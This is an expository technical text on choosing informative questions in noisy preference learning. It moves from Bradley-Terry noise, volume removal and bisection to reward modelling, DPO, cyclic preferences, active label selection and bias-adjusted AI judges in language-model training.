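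## When an even split is the wrong target

The case for evenly split questions assumes that a person errs as often on close calls as on easy ones. If close calls produce more errors, as the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models predict, one evenly split question can be much more informative than another. A learner that chooses questions only by their split may then ask about choices the person can only guess at.

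### Two sources of uncertainty about an answer

As before, the information gain of a question is the uncertainty about the answer now minus what would remain if the learner knew θ:

gain = H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)].

The second term is large when even someone who knew the person's weights exactly could not predict the answer. Under symmetric noise, this term is the same for every question, so an even split is the best target.

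Under Bradley–Terry noise, the second term depends on the utility gap. A person with a gap of 3 between two options picks the better one 95% of the time, so the entropy of their choice is 0.275 bits. With a gap of 0.1, they pick the better one 52.5% of the time, and the entropy is 0.998 bits.

Maximum entropy sampling, an older method that Houlsby and colleagues review, uses only the first term. This works when the noise is the same at every input, as in the problems the method was designed for. In classification the noise varies, and the method can keep selecting points near the boundary between classes, such as comparisons between two almost equal options, because it cannot separate the learner's ignorance from noise in the observations.

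### Two balanced questions under Bradley–Terry

Suppose the learner has narrowed a person's weights to (3, 1), which favours warmth, or (1, 3), which favours liveliness, with equal probability. It could ask the person to choose between two holidays that differ by 0.05 points on each feature, one warmer and the other livelier, for a utility gap of +0.1 or −0.1. Or it could use holidays that differ by 1.5 points on each feature, for a gap of +3 or −3. Both questions have the same hyperplane and the same even split.

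| Question | Entropy of the answer now | Entropy if θ were known | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical holidays | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Gap ±0.1, split 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Gap ±1, split 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| Gap ±3, split 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Gap ±3, split 90/10 | 0.579 | 0.275 | 0.303 |

The wide question yields about 400 times as much information as the narrow one. Its answer multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by e³, or about 20, while the narrow question's answer multiplies them by only 1.1. Even a lopsided question with a wide gap beats a balanced one with a gap of 1. A choice between two identical holidays is perfectly balanced, because each answer is equally likely, but it teaches the learner nothing.

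A learner that assumes the symmetric channel does worse than waste the narrow question. With ε = 0.15 its multipliers are 1.7 and 0.3, but the answer is right only 52.5% of the time, so the logarithm of the probability of the true θ changes on average by

0.525 × log₂ 1.7 + 0.475 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.42 bits.

On average, each answer pushes the learner away from the truth, even though its entropy falls by about 0.39 bits per answer, as its model predicts. The learner breaks even when answers are 69% accurate, which under Bradley–Terry corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.8. Questions with smaller gaps mislead this learner on average.

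A researcher can detect the problem by repeating questions and sorting them by estimated gap. Under the symmetric channel with ε = 0.15, people give the same answer twice 74.5% of the time, whatever the gap. Under Bradley–Terry, they do so 50% of the time at a gap of 0.1, 61% at a gap of 1 and 91% at a gap of 3. Consistency may also fall during a survey because the learner asks about smaller gaps as its estimate of θ improves. Fatigue causes the same decline, but a tired person also makes mistakes on easy questions, so repeating an early easy question at the end distinguishes fatigue from shrinking gaps.

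### Volume removal and trivial questions

Roboticists met this problem when they began to teach robots by comparison. The robot shows a person two ways of moving, the person picks one, and the robot infers the weights of a linear reward function. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Its beliefs are uniform between 0 and 10 metres per second, so it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. That question splits its beliefs in half, but the person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

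The rule that leads to such questions is volume removal. The learner multiplies its prior by the probability of the answer and does not rescale, so the total shrinks, and it chooses the question with the largest expected shrinkage. If the learner predicts the first option with probability p, that answer removes 1 − p and the other removes p, so the expected removal is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

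This is the information gain with 2p(1 − p) in place of the entropy in the first term, and without the second term. Its maximum is one half, at p = 1/2. With K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that K copies of the same option reach it, so the rule gives its highest score to a question whose answer gives no information about preferences.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice because, as Bıyık and colleagues explain, the optimisation has many local optima, and search methods usually stop at one of them before they find the trivial question. A better optimiser would have found that question more often, and the robots would have learned more slowly.

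Information gain rates the trivial question at zero, the lowest possible value, and takes the same order of computation as the even-split criterion. But the model of how people answer has to change too. Bıyık and colleagues compute the gain under a Bradley–Terry model, and a learner that computed it under the symmetric channel would still accept a comparison of 4.9 against 5.1. They acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of how people answer.

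The two rules, information gain and volume removal, were compared in four simulated tasks, including driving a car near another vehicle and tossing an object into a basket. Each task used 100 random weight vectors, and each rule picked its questions from 500,000 random pairs. Information gain learned faster in all four tasks. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

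Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In both simulations they could also tell the options apart significantly more often, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information gain. The groups were small. The participants had also ranked the features first to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users' answers are probably noisier than these results suggest.

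Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "About Equal" button, which directly measures how many questions are too close. Their model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. At δ = 1, the value in their simulations, a person presses the button 46% of the time when the options have equal utility and 10% of the time when the gap is 3. The button reduced wrong answers, and in three of the four tasks the presses also clearly helped the learner, because a press is evidence that θ lies near the hyperplane. A rising share of presses during a survey is the clearest sign that the learner is choosing questions by the split alone.

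The earlier proof that planning ahead is unnecessary no longer applies once the gain varies between questions, because it relied on a question worth the full channel capacity being available at every step. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a weaker guarantee for choosing greedily, based on the diminishing returns of a fixed set of questions. The later, longer article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), drops this claim because the diminishing-returns property does not carry over to questions that depend on earlier answers. Greedy choice is still a reasonable heuristic here, but no proof supports it.

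The other concerns when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, measured in bits, and prove that the learner should stop when no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost. Under the symmetric channel, a learner that can invent alternatives can always find a question with an expected gain of 0.390 bits, so it would never stop if the cost were constant and below that. With gap-dependent noise, the largest available gain shrinks as the learner closes in on θ, so the learner eventually stops.

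### Looking for uncertainty about the gap

For a learner whose beliefs are already fairly narrow, the two terms combine into a simple approximation. Let p be the predicted probability of the first option, and let s be the standard deviation of the utility gap across the learner's posterior, in units of the Bradley–Terry noise. The gain is then about

s² × p(1 − p) / (2 ln 2).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an even split, and s² is larger when the plausible people differ more on the question. An 80/20 question scores higher than a 50/50 one when the spread s of its gap is more than 1.25 times as large.

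Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active Embedding Search via Noisy Paired Comparisons*, turned the same two demands into a rule called equiprobable max-variance. They use the ideal-point model, which places similar items close together on a map. The rule selects a pair whose items have equal predicted chances of being chosen and whose hyperplane cuts across the direction in which the person's position is most uncertain. If the variance in that direction is large, the person probably lies far from the hyperplane, on one side or the other, and will answer reliably.

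They prove that the gain of an evenly split comparison has a lower bound that rises with the variance across the cut. They also prove that when the noise is low, the rule shrinks the posterior's volume at a nearly optimal rate.

Finding the split of every candidate pair takes as much work as computing the information gain. With 1,000 posterior samples and 10,000 candidate pairs, that is ten million evaluations. A faster rule, mean-cut max-variance, only requires the hyperplane to pass through the average of the samples. The work then grows with the number of samples plus the number of pairs, about 11,000 here. However, the rule has no convergence guarantee.

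To test the rules, Canal and colleagues built a four-dimensional map of 10,000 foods from about a million human comparisons and estimated the noise from the same kind of data. They then simulated the answers of users placed at random points on the map, rather than asking real people. They report a 7.5-fold speed-up for the mean-cut rule, and preliminary evidence that the methods tolerate a wrong noise model.

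The demand for variance also helps the learner that spent 26 balanced questions on warmth and liveliness and never asked about price. With gap-dependent noise it would change the subject of its own accord. For Thurstone's normal noise, the formulas of Houlsby and colleagues give the gain of a balanced question as approximately

1 − √(c / (s² + c)), with c = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09,

where s is again the standard deviation of the gap, in units of the noise in one comparison. Once the learner knows the trade-off between warmth and liveliness well enough that s has fallen to 0.1, another question about it yields 0.005 bits. If s is still 3 for a question about price, that question yields 0.67. The symmetric channel rates both at 0.390.

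A researcher who suspects this kind of neglect can compute s for each past question from stored posterior samples. The neglect also shows up in the answers, where prediction errors on held-out questions cluster on one feature while the total entropy looks normal.

### Options that are too different

Bradley–Terry noise has its own weakness. The information gain keeps growing with the gap between the two options, so a learner free to choose the options will offer the most extreme pair it can construct. Lapses limit the gain, but widening the gap still never reduces it. If a person answers 5% of questions at random, even an enormous gap yields at most 0.83 bits.

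Nadagouda and colleagues think an even split can be the wrong target, because people have little common ground for comparing very dissimilar things. Their review of existing models shows how much the choice of noise matters. With a constant noise setting in the ideal-point model, the learner favours items that are far apart. If the setting is scaled by the distance between the items, only the position of the hyperplane matters. In a third version, from Canal and colleagues, answers become less reliable as the items move apart.

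In the new model, the noise in each perceived distance is proportional to the squared distance itself. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the person's ideal to the two items, the chance of choosing the first is a logistic function of

(d₂² − d₁²) / (σ₀ √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴)),

where σ₀ sets the noise level. Only the ratio of the distances matters. The ratio is close to one when the items are nearly the same, and also when both are far from the ideal, and in either case the person is close to guessing.

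Suppose someone's ideal temperature is 26°C, but the learner estimates it at 25°C and asks about pairs centred on 25°C. In the table, σ₀ = 0.3 and the constant-noise model is set to match on the middle pair.

| Pair of temperatures | Error, constant noise | Error, noise proportional to squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 24.9°C or 25.1°C | 42% | 29% |
| 24°C or 26°C | 3% | 3% |
| 15°C or 35°C | almost 0% | 29% |

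All three questions ask whether the ideal is above or below 25°C. A learner with the symmetric channel has no reason to prefer any of them, one with constant noise would choose the last pair, and one with the new model would choose the middle one.

The accompanying method, Info-Synth, constructs a question in three steps. First, it puts the midpoint of the two items at the learner's average estimate, which makes the split even. Second, it lines the items up along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, as Canal and colleagues do. Third, it searches along that line for the separation with the least expected noise, which is moderate. If the learner must use existing items, Info-Synth shortlists the pairs closest to this ideal and computes the information gain only for those.

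In simulations with four features, Info-Synth and a rival method that also constructs its questions did about equally well at very low noise, and Info-Synth did better at σ₀ = 0.1. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the rival is an imperfect baseline because it wasn't designed for their response model. On a dataset of text summaries with human preference labels, searching only the shortlist predicted one randomly chosen user's choices about as well as searching every pair, and took much less time. The method also did best at tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. These tests show that Info-Synth is fast and works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show that people become unreliable on very dissimilar pairs.

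A researcher could test that premise for a given set of alternatives by repeating narrow, moderate and wide pairs, all with about the same midpoint. Under Bradley–Terry, agreement rises steadily towards 100% as the pairs get wider. With lapses of 5%, it levels off at about 95%. If the new model is right, agreement rises and then falls back towards 50%.

### Noise that grows near the target

In a search along a line, balanced questions eventually all become close calls. For the person with θ = (3, 1), the target is 0.75, and the two options in the comparison that tests a threshold t differ in utility by 3 − 4t. Under Bradley–Terry, the person picks the worse option 27% of the time at t = 0.5, 45% at t = 0.7 and 49% at t = 0.74.

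*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* warns that plain probabilistic bisection can fail completely under these conditions. It asks too close to the target, where answers are nearly coin tosses, and the posterior does not settle on the true value. Frazier and colleagues, who repeat each question until the evidence is strong, stop when the lead of one answer over the other after m answers reaches

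√(2m (ln(m + 1) + ln(1/γ))).

The leading answer is then wrong with probability at most γ/2, so γ = 0.3 brings the flip rate back to 0.15 or lower. By this formula, the average lead reaches the boundary after about 17 answers if each is right 85% of the time, but only after about 1,700 if each is right 55% of the time.

The error of the estimate shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the total number of answers. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes over a hundred times as many answers, whereas with a constant flip rate of 0.15 it takes about nine more answers. Frazier and colleagues have in mind computer simulations, which can run all night, but a person won't answer the same question 1,700 times.

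*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection* finds that this test performs poorly on small budgets. Its method instead repeats each question a fixed number of times, estimates the person's accuracy at that point from the answers, and uses the estimate to update the posterior. It picks points at random from the posterior, which keeps early errors in the accuracy estimates from building up. The estimates are too high near the target, because the learner assumes the majority answer is right. On average, the more common side in ten tosses of a fair coin comes up 62% of the time, so a person who guesses on ten repeats of a question looks 62% accurate.

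A learner that knows how the noise grows can do much better without repeating any questions. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals*, by Chakraborty, Das and Magdon-Ismail, studies a target hidden by normally distributed noise, where each answer reports only whether the target plus noise is above a threshold. The learner always sets the threshold at its current average estimate, where the answers are noisiest. It provably converges, and it needs nearly as few questions as a learner that sees the noisy value itself. This is because, under the paper's update formulas, once the learner's uncertainty is small compared with the noise, a yes-or-no answer reduces its variance about 64% (2/π) as much as seeing the noisy value would.

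An even split is still best in this setting, because every threshold on the line has the same spread s if the size of the weights is known, and the approximation s² × p(1 − p) is then largest at p = 1/2. Plain bisection fails because it updates as though the answers were more reliable than they are. A researcher can see this mismatch by plotting the share of people's answers that favour the warmer holiday against the threshold. The share would drop suddenly from 85% to 15% at the target if the flip rate were constant, but would fall smoothly through 50% if the noise depended on the gap.

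### Errors that persist

Majority voting, power-one tests and estimates of the flip rate all assume that repeated answers to a question are independent. Nowak states this assumption explicitly for generalised binary search, and also assumes that each answer is more likely right than wrong. Independence is plausible when the errors come from a measuring instrument, as *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) points out. In many other applications, according to *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016), a test either cannot be repeated or gives the same outcome each time.

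Suppose a person's first answer is right with probability 0.85, and they then repeat it four times from memory. The learner multiplies the odds by 5.7 for each of the five answers and ends up assigning 99.98% probability to an answer that is right 85% of the time. Using the repeats to estimate the flip rate is worse. Perfect agreement gives an estimate of ε = 0, and a learner that uses this estimate will go back to elimination and discard the true θ at the person's first mistake.

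Persistent errors do no harm as long as the learner asks each question once and the errors on different questions are independent. The second condition is harder to meet. Someone who wrongly believes that a resort is noisy will misjudge every comparison that includes it, and because those answers agree with one another perfectly, the learner will take the mistake for a preference.

Disguised repeats of a question can show whether people are remembering their earlier answers. In the linear model only the difference between the options matters, so adding the same amount of warmth to both holidays makes the question look different but leaves it equivalent. If people agree with themselves 98% of the time on exact repeats but 75% on disguised ones, the 75% figure is the better guide to the flip rate. A mistaken belief about one option instead causes prediction errors that cluster on the questions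 containing that option and go in the same direction.

Choosing questions well is also harder when errors persist. The scoring rule of Golovin and colleagues, based on pairs of rival hypotheses, keeps its guarantee when errors are correlated and when tests differ in cost. They used a fast approximation in an experiment with human subjects to test which of several economic theories best describes how people choose under risk. But the rule needs a list of the error patterns that could occur. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* notes that such results apply to simple models or rely on strict assumptions about the noise, and that the general case is much less understood.

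## Noisy comparisons in the training of language models

Language models learn from comparisons much as the travel company's learner does. A person reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person picks the first response is σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. The penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice, and fitting minimises the total penalty.

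The developers next train the language model to write high-scoring responses while keeping it close to the original model. This two-stage method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It minimises the same penalty, but a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the language model's current probability of writing it to the original model's probability.

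### Capping the penalty for one label

The Bradley–Terry penalty has no upper limit. If the reward model rates one response 10 points above another and the person picks the lower-rated one, the penalty is about 10. One careless choice can therefore count as much as many careful ones.

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, limited this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however large the difference between the options. The probability of picking the first response becomes

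0.9 × σ(Δ) + 0.05.

This model is Bradley–Terry with symmetric noise, or equivalently a lapse rate of 10%. Every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so the penalty for any label is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The table shows the penalty for a label that contradicts the reward model, and the slope of that penalty, which determines how strongly the label pulls the two scores back together during training.

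| Gap that the label contradicts | Penalty, Bradley–Terry | Penalty, 10% random answers | Pull, Bradley–Terry | Pull, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the most surprising labels have the largest effect on the fit. With the extra term, moderately surprising labels have the largest effect, and extremely surprising ones have almost no effect.

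The random-answer term also keeps random clicks from shrinking large score gaps. Suppose people click at random on 10% of questions, so that when one response is far better, they pick it 95% of the time. Plain Bradley–Terry then estimates a gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, however large the true gap is. With the random-answer term, the same labels are consistent with any large gap.

If the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, the cap also leaves the correct labels with almost no influence. The term is therefore safer when training starts from scores that are close together. The usual DPO penalty has no such term, so every contradictory label keeps its full influence.

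### Estimating attention without repeating questions

Earlier sections estimated the flip rate by asking people the same question twice. That is hard to do with chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses to their own prompt and click the one they prefer. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that the company cannot control what users ask or require them to answer the same question again.

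They give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If a fraction p of people would prefer the first response, the user picks it with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

This formula describes a user who judges properly with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. When one response is clearly better, so that p is 0 or 1, it reduces to the symmetric channel with α = η and a flip rate of (1 − η)/2.

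To estimate a user's attentiveness η, Cai and Li generate the two responses with language models of different quality. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 98% of the time, a user with η = 0.2 picks it only about 60% of the time, and the difference is clear over 50 answers. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and how attentiveness varies across users. The company then discards the labels of the least attentive users.

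Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. In one population, 80% of users had η = 0.98 and 20% had η = 0.2, which gives an average flip rate of 0.088. If every question were balanced, the capacity formula would give 0.57 bits per label for the pooled data. Using only the labels from the attentive 80% would give 0.92 bits per label and about 29% more information in total.

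Filtering helped in the simulation. On one set of prompts, a model trained with DPO on all the labels beat the original model 63% of the time, and one trained on the filtered labels beat it 67% of the time. On another set, filtering raised the win rate from 67% to 73%. But when both responses came from the same language model, attentive and careless users looked alike, and filtering did not help.

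The main experiments assume that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often, but real users would be harder to sort. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive but have different tastes from most people, or might be guessing on most questions. Cai and Li show that we cannot tell which from the answers alone. A company that filters this way could discard the labels of a minority with consistent but unusual preferences.

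Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, put a value on noisy labels. They train a language model on N clean labels from people and M labels that the model produces itself, with a symmetric flip rate ε. By their theorem, adding the model's own labels divides the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one by at least

√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)²/N).

Each noisy label counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, which is 0.49 at ε = 0.15 and 0.04 at ε = 0.4. The assumption of symmetric noise is doubtful when a model produces its own labels. Xu and colleagues look for cases where the model repeatedly reaches the same wrong answer and send them to people to check.

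### What a single score leaves out

Giving each response a single score cannot represent a cycle, including the majority cycle that arises from pooling the choices of consistent people such as Ana, Ben and Chloe. Under Bradley–Terry, differences between scores are log odds, so the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A always sum to zero. They therefore cannot all be positive, as a cycle would require.

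Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a result from game theory to split people's preferences into a part that scores can represent and a part they cannot. Any table of the log odds that one response is preferred to another splits in exactly one way into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder, which averages to zero for each response across its opponents. A response's score is its average log odds against all the responses, itself included.

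Suppose A beats B with log odds of 2, B beats C with log odds of 2, and C beats A with log odds of 1. A's score is (0 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, B's is 0 and C's is −1/3. The difference between the scores of A and B is 1/3, which leaves 5/3 of their log odds of 2 unexplained. The remainder is also 5/3 for B over C and for C over A. This equals the sum of the log odds around the cycle, 5, divided by three.

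Their reward model gives each response a score and a unit vector with a few entries. In the smallest version the vector has two entries, so each response is a point on a circle. The cyclic part of a comparison is then proportional to the sine of the angle between the two points. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No point on the circle beats all three, but a fourth response can if its score is high enough.

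Huang and colleagues compared their model with Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the best of four responses.

| Base network | Bradley–Terry | Cyclic vectors only (best version) | Scores plus cyclic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

They then trained language models using these reward models, giving the cyclic part no weight in the first round and more in later rounds. With the Gemma reward model, the resulting model won 46.8% of comparisons judged by GPT models on a benchmark of hard prompts, compared with 40.9% for standard training with Bradley–Terry scores.

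These gains are weak evidence that human preferences are cyclic. The benchmark does not test cycles, so the improvement may come from the extra flexibility. The differences are also small compared with the effects of design choices. In a larger version of the Llama model, removing the requirement that vectors have length one raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

Random answers can also produce a false cyclic component in such a model. Suppose a person's scores for A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0, and they answer 10% of questions at random. They pick A over B 90.7% of the time, B over C 90.7% of the time, and A over C 94.8% of the time. The log odds are 2.28, 2.28 and 2.90, so the sum around the cycle is 2.28 + 2.28 − 2.90 = 1.66 instead of zero. A model without a random-answer term would assign this person a cyclic component of 0.55 on every comparison, although their preferences are transitive. Developers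 should therefore account for random answers before they interpret a cyclic component as a preference.

### Training a language model on cyclic preferences

If preferences are cyclic, "the best response" has no clear meaning, so a training method needs another goal. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) compare three goals on the majority cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C like Ana, 30% B, C, A like Ben, and 30% C, A, B like Chloe. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

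With a single reward, the winner depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect. The fitted scores put A first if the data contain no comparisons of A with C, B first if they contain none of A with B, and C first if they contain none of B with C.

Nash learning treats training as a game between two players who each choose a distribution over responses. The solution is a distribution that no other response beats on average. Here the model gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. This solution does not depend on which pairs the developers collected, but it makes the model's answers random even when users want a consistent one.

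In the Stackelberg method, a leader writes a response, and a follower then sees it and writes one that people would prefer. The follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader expects this and writes A, which loses by the smallest majority.

This gives users an efficient way to ask for another answer. If the three groups are equally common, someone who wants A has a 56% chance of getting it within two samples from the Nash solution and a 70% chance within three. With the follower, these chances rise to 67% and 100%, because it cycles through the three answers.

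Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in all three ways and used a model of human preferences to score the responses. The leader roughly tied with the Nash-trained model. The follower's responses beat the Nash model's 59% of the time and the single-reward model's 66% of the time. The extra turn alone does not explain this, since the Nash model's attempts to improve its own responses won only 49% of the time.

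In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower won 44.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 33.4% for a DPO model trained from the same starting point. But it followed checkable instructions 61.9% of the time, against 75.2% for DPO.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, use repeated revision as the training goal itself. Let U(x, y) measure how strongly people prefer y to x, for example in log odds. From a current response x, the method draws the next response y with probability proportional to

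e^(U(x, y)) × (the original model's probability of writing y).

Repeating this step forms a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. The chain converges to a fixed distribution over responses, which becomes the target.

If U comes from a single score, the chain reaches the RLHF solution exactly in one step. Koriyama and Liang measure how far U is from this case by the largest sum of U around any three responses. The distance from U to the nearest score-based U is at least one third of that sum and at most the full sum. The chain settles faster when this distance is smaller. When it is small, the chain and the Nash solution differ from RLHF in nearly the same way, and two steps capture most of the difference.

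Their check is a simulation with 20 options, so it does not show a gain for real language models. In practice, it is useful for testing whether the more complicated methods are worth using. If the sums around triples of responses are near zero, a single score per response loses little information.

A system that knows something about its users can also handle majority cycles more simply, by giving different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups of users that may overlap. They measure distortion, the average satisfaction a group would get from the best fixed mix of responses divided by the average it actually gets.

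They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a single Nash solution. In the cycle above, a system that knew each user's type could remove the cycle by giving all of them their favourite.

### Does choosing the pairs help?

Human labels are expensive, so developers want to collect only the informative ones. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this selective labeling works for DPO when the training pairs come from the current version of the language model. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions, using labels from AI judges.

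Actively selecting which pairs to label gave no consistent gain over choosing them at random, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses are already varied enough for a random sample to be informative.

The exception was Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy changed by less than half a point. Win rates can also be misleading, since some models beat their starting point more than 90% of the time while their general accuracy fell by over 10 points.

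This experiment did not test balanced questions. The selector first took the prompts with the highest entropy, which measures how varied the model's responses are, not how uncertain the learner is about people's choices. It then took the pairs with the largest gap between the two estimated rewards. The learner can best predict people's choices on these pairs, so they are the furthest from an even split.

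A large gap in reward between two options makes an answer more reliable, but a good question also needs a winner the learner cannot predict. The selector used a single estimate of the rewards, which cannot distinguish the learner's uncertainty about them from noise in the answers.

Xu and colleagues obtained better results from similar selectors on mathematics problems. After four rounds, a model that began at 23.5% on a set of school problems reached 34.6% with random pairs and between 36.6% and 39.4% with three existing selectors. The best of the three combined entropy with the certainty of the preference, much as Oh and colleagues' selector does. On harder competition problems, all three were slightly behind random choice after the first round. Mathematics problems have right answers and the starting model got most of them wrong, so well-chosen labels had more room to improve it.

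The learner in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) chooses questions closer to those the theory recommends. It has a fixed pool of response pairs and aims to predict the preferred response in every one. For each pair, it estimates the gap between the two responses and a margin of error. It then requests a label for the pair with the largest uncertainty, defined as the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap.

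| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | Largest gap, or largest margin of error |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Zhao and Jun |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Closest to a tie |

The learner can already predict the winner of pair 1, and pair 3 is so close that a person would be guessing. Pair 2 has a fairly even split and a much wider range of plausible gaps than pair 3, so it scores well on both terms of the information gain.

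Zhao and Jun bound the number of labels that a related but more elaborate algorithm needs. Their bound depends on the difficulty of the particular pool, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The main quantity in the bound is the variance of a pair's estimated gap divided by the square of its true gap, for the hardest pair under the best allocation of labels. No method can succeed with far fewer labels, as long as the true gaps are not very large.

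They also give an example in which the simpler rule is provably wasteful. Each of d pairs tests a different feature, and every gap is 1 except one small gap of size g. The simpler rule, which labels the pair with the largest margin of error, needs on the order of d/g² labels because the learner keeps labelling pairs it has already settled. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/g². With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

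On a public dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses, the simple version of their rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than random selection and four other rules did. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie gave less accurate predictions at first but nearly caught up. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a weighted sum of its features. The experiment is therefore closer to the linear model of earlier sections than to DPO, which changes the whole network, and this may partly explain why their results differ from those of Oh and colleagues.

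### Judges with a consistent bias

Developers often replace people with AI judges, language models that compare responses cheaply. Their errors are not symmetric, and a fixed noise table cannot describe them either, because the errors depend on the content of the responses. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, write the judge's log odds as the human log odds plus a bias:

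judge's log odds = θ·x + a·w,

where x holds the differences between the two responses that matter to people, w holds the differences that sway the judge, and a is the strength of each bias.

Suppose people prefer the shorter of two responses 62% of the time, which is log odds of 0.5. A judge that adds 1 to the log odds of the longer response will then prefer the longer one 62% of the time, and collecting more labels from this judge will make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Symmetric noise with a flip rate below one half pulls a majority towards 50% but never reverses it, so enough labels will still reveal which response people prefer.

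The learner's choice of questions can make the judge's bias worse. Suppose that in a large reference set, the longer response is the more polite one half the time. The judge's bias toward longer responses then has no effect on the estimated value of politeness. But if the learner selects pairs in which the longer response is usually also the more polite one, it will attribute the effect of length to politeness. Comparing the judge's choices with people's on the reference set would not reveal this error.

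Du and colleagues therefore estimate the human weights and the judge's biases together, and count only the information that distinguishes them. With one human feature and one source of bias, the information from the judge's labels is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the bias across the selected pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% remains. A small set of human labels helps separate the weights from the biases. Their method then picks the pairs that most reduce the errors that would change the language model's responses.

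They tested it with 17 AI judges on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between responses. The main measure was regret, the loss from using the learned rewards instead of reference rewards fitted to a separate set of human votes.

| Selection method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
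| Same design without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues | 1.99 | 58.3% |

The adjusted method had 29% less regret than the unadjusted version, but its gains on held-out choices were tiny, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how well the reference represents what people want. The entropy rule, whose name suggests that it picks the comparisons with the most uncertain answers, did much worse than random choice, so uncertainty about a biased judge's answer is a poor guide to uncertainty about people's preferences.

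The adjustment also depends on knowing which features sway the judge. Du and colleagues learn these from earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. In a simulation with 960 new labels from the judge and 960 from people, the adjusted method did worse than the unadjusted one when the earlier data were scarce. The two did equally well with about 960 earlier comparisons, and the adjusted method did better with twice that number.
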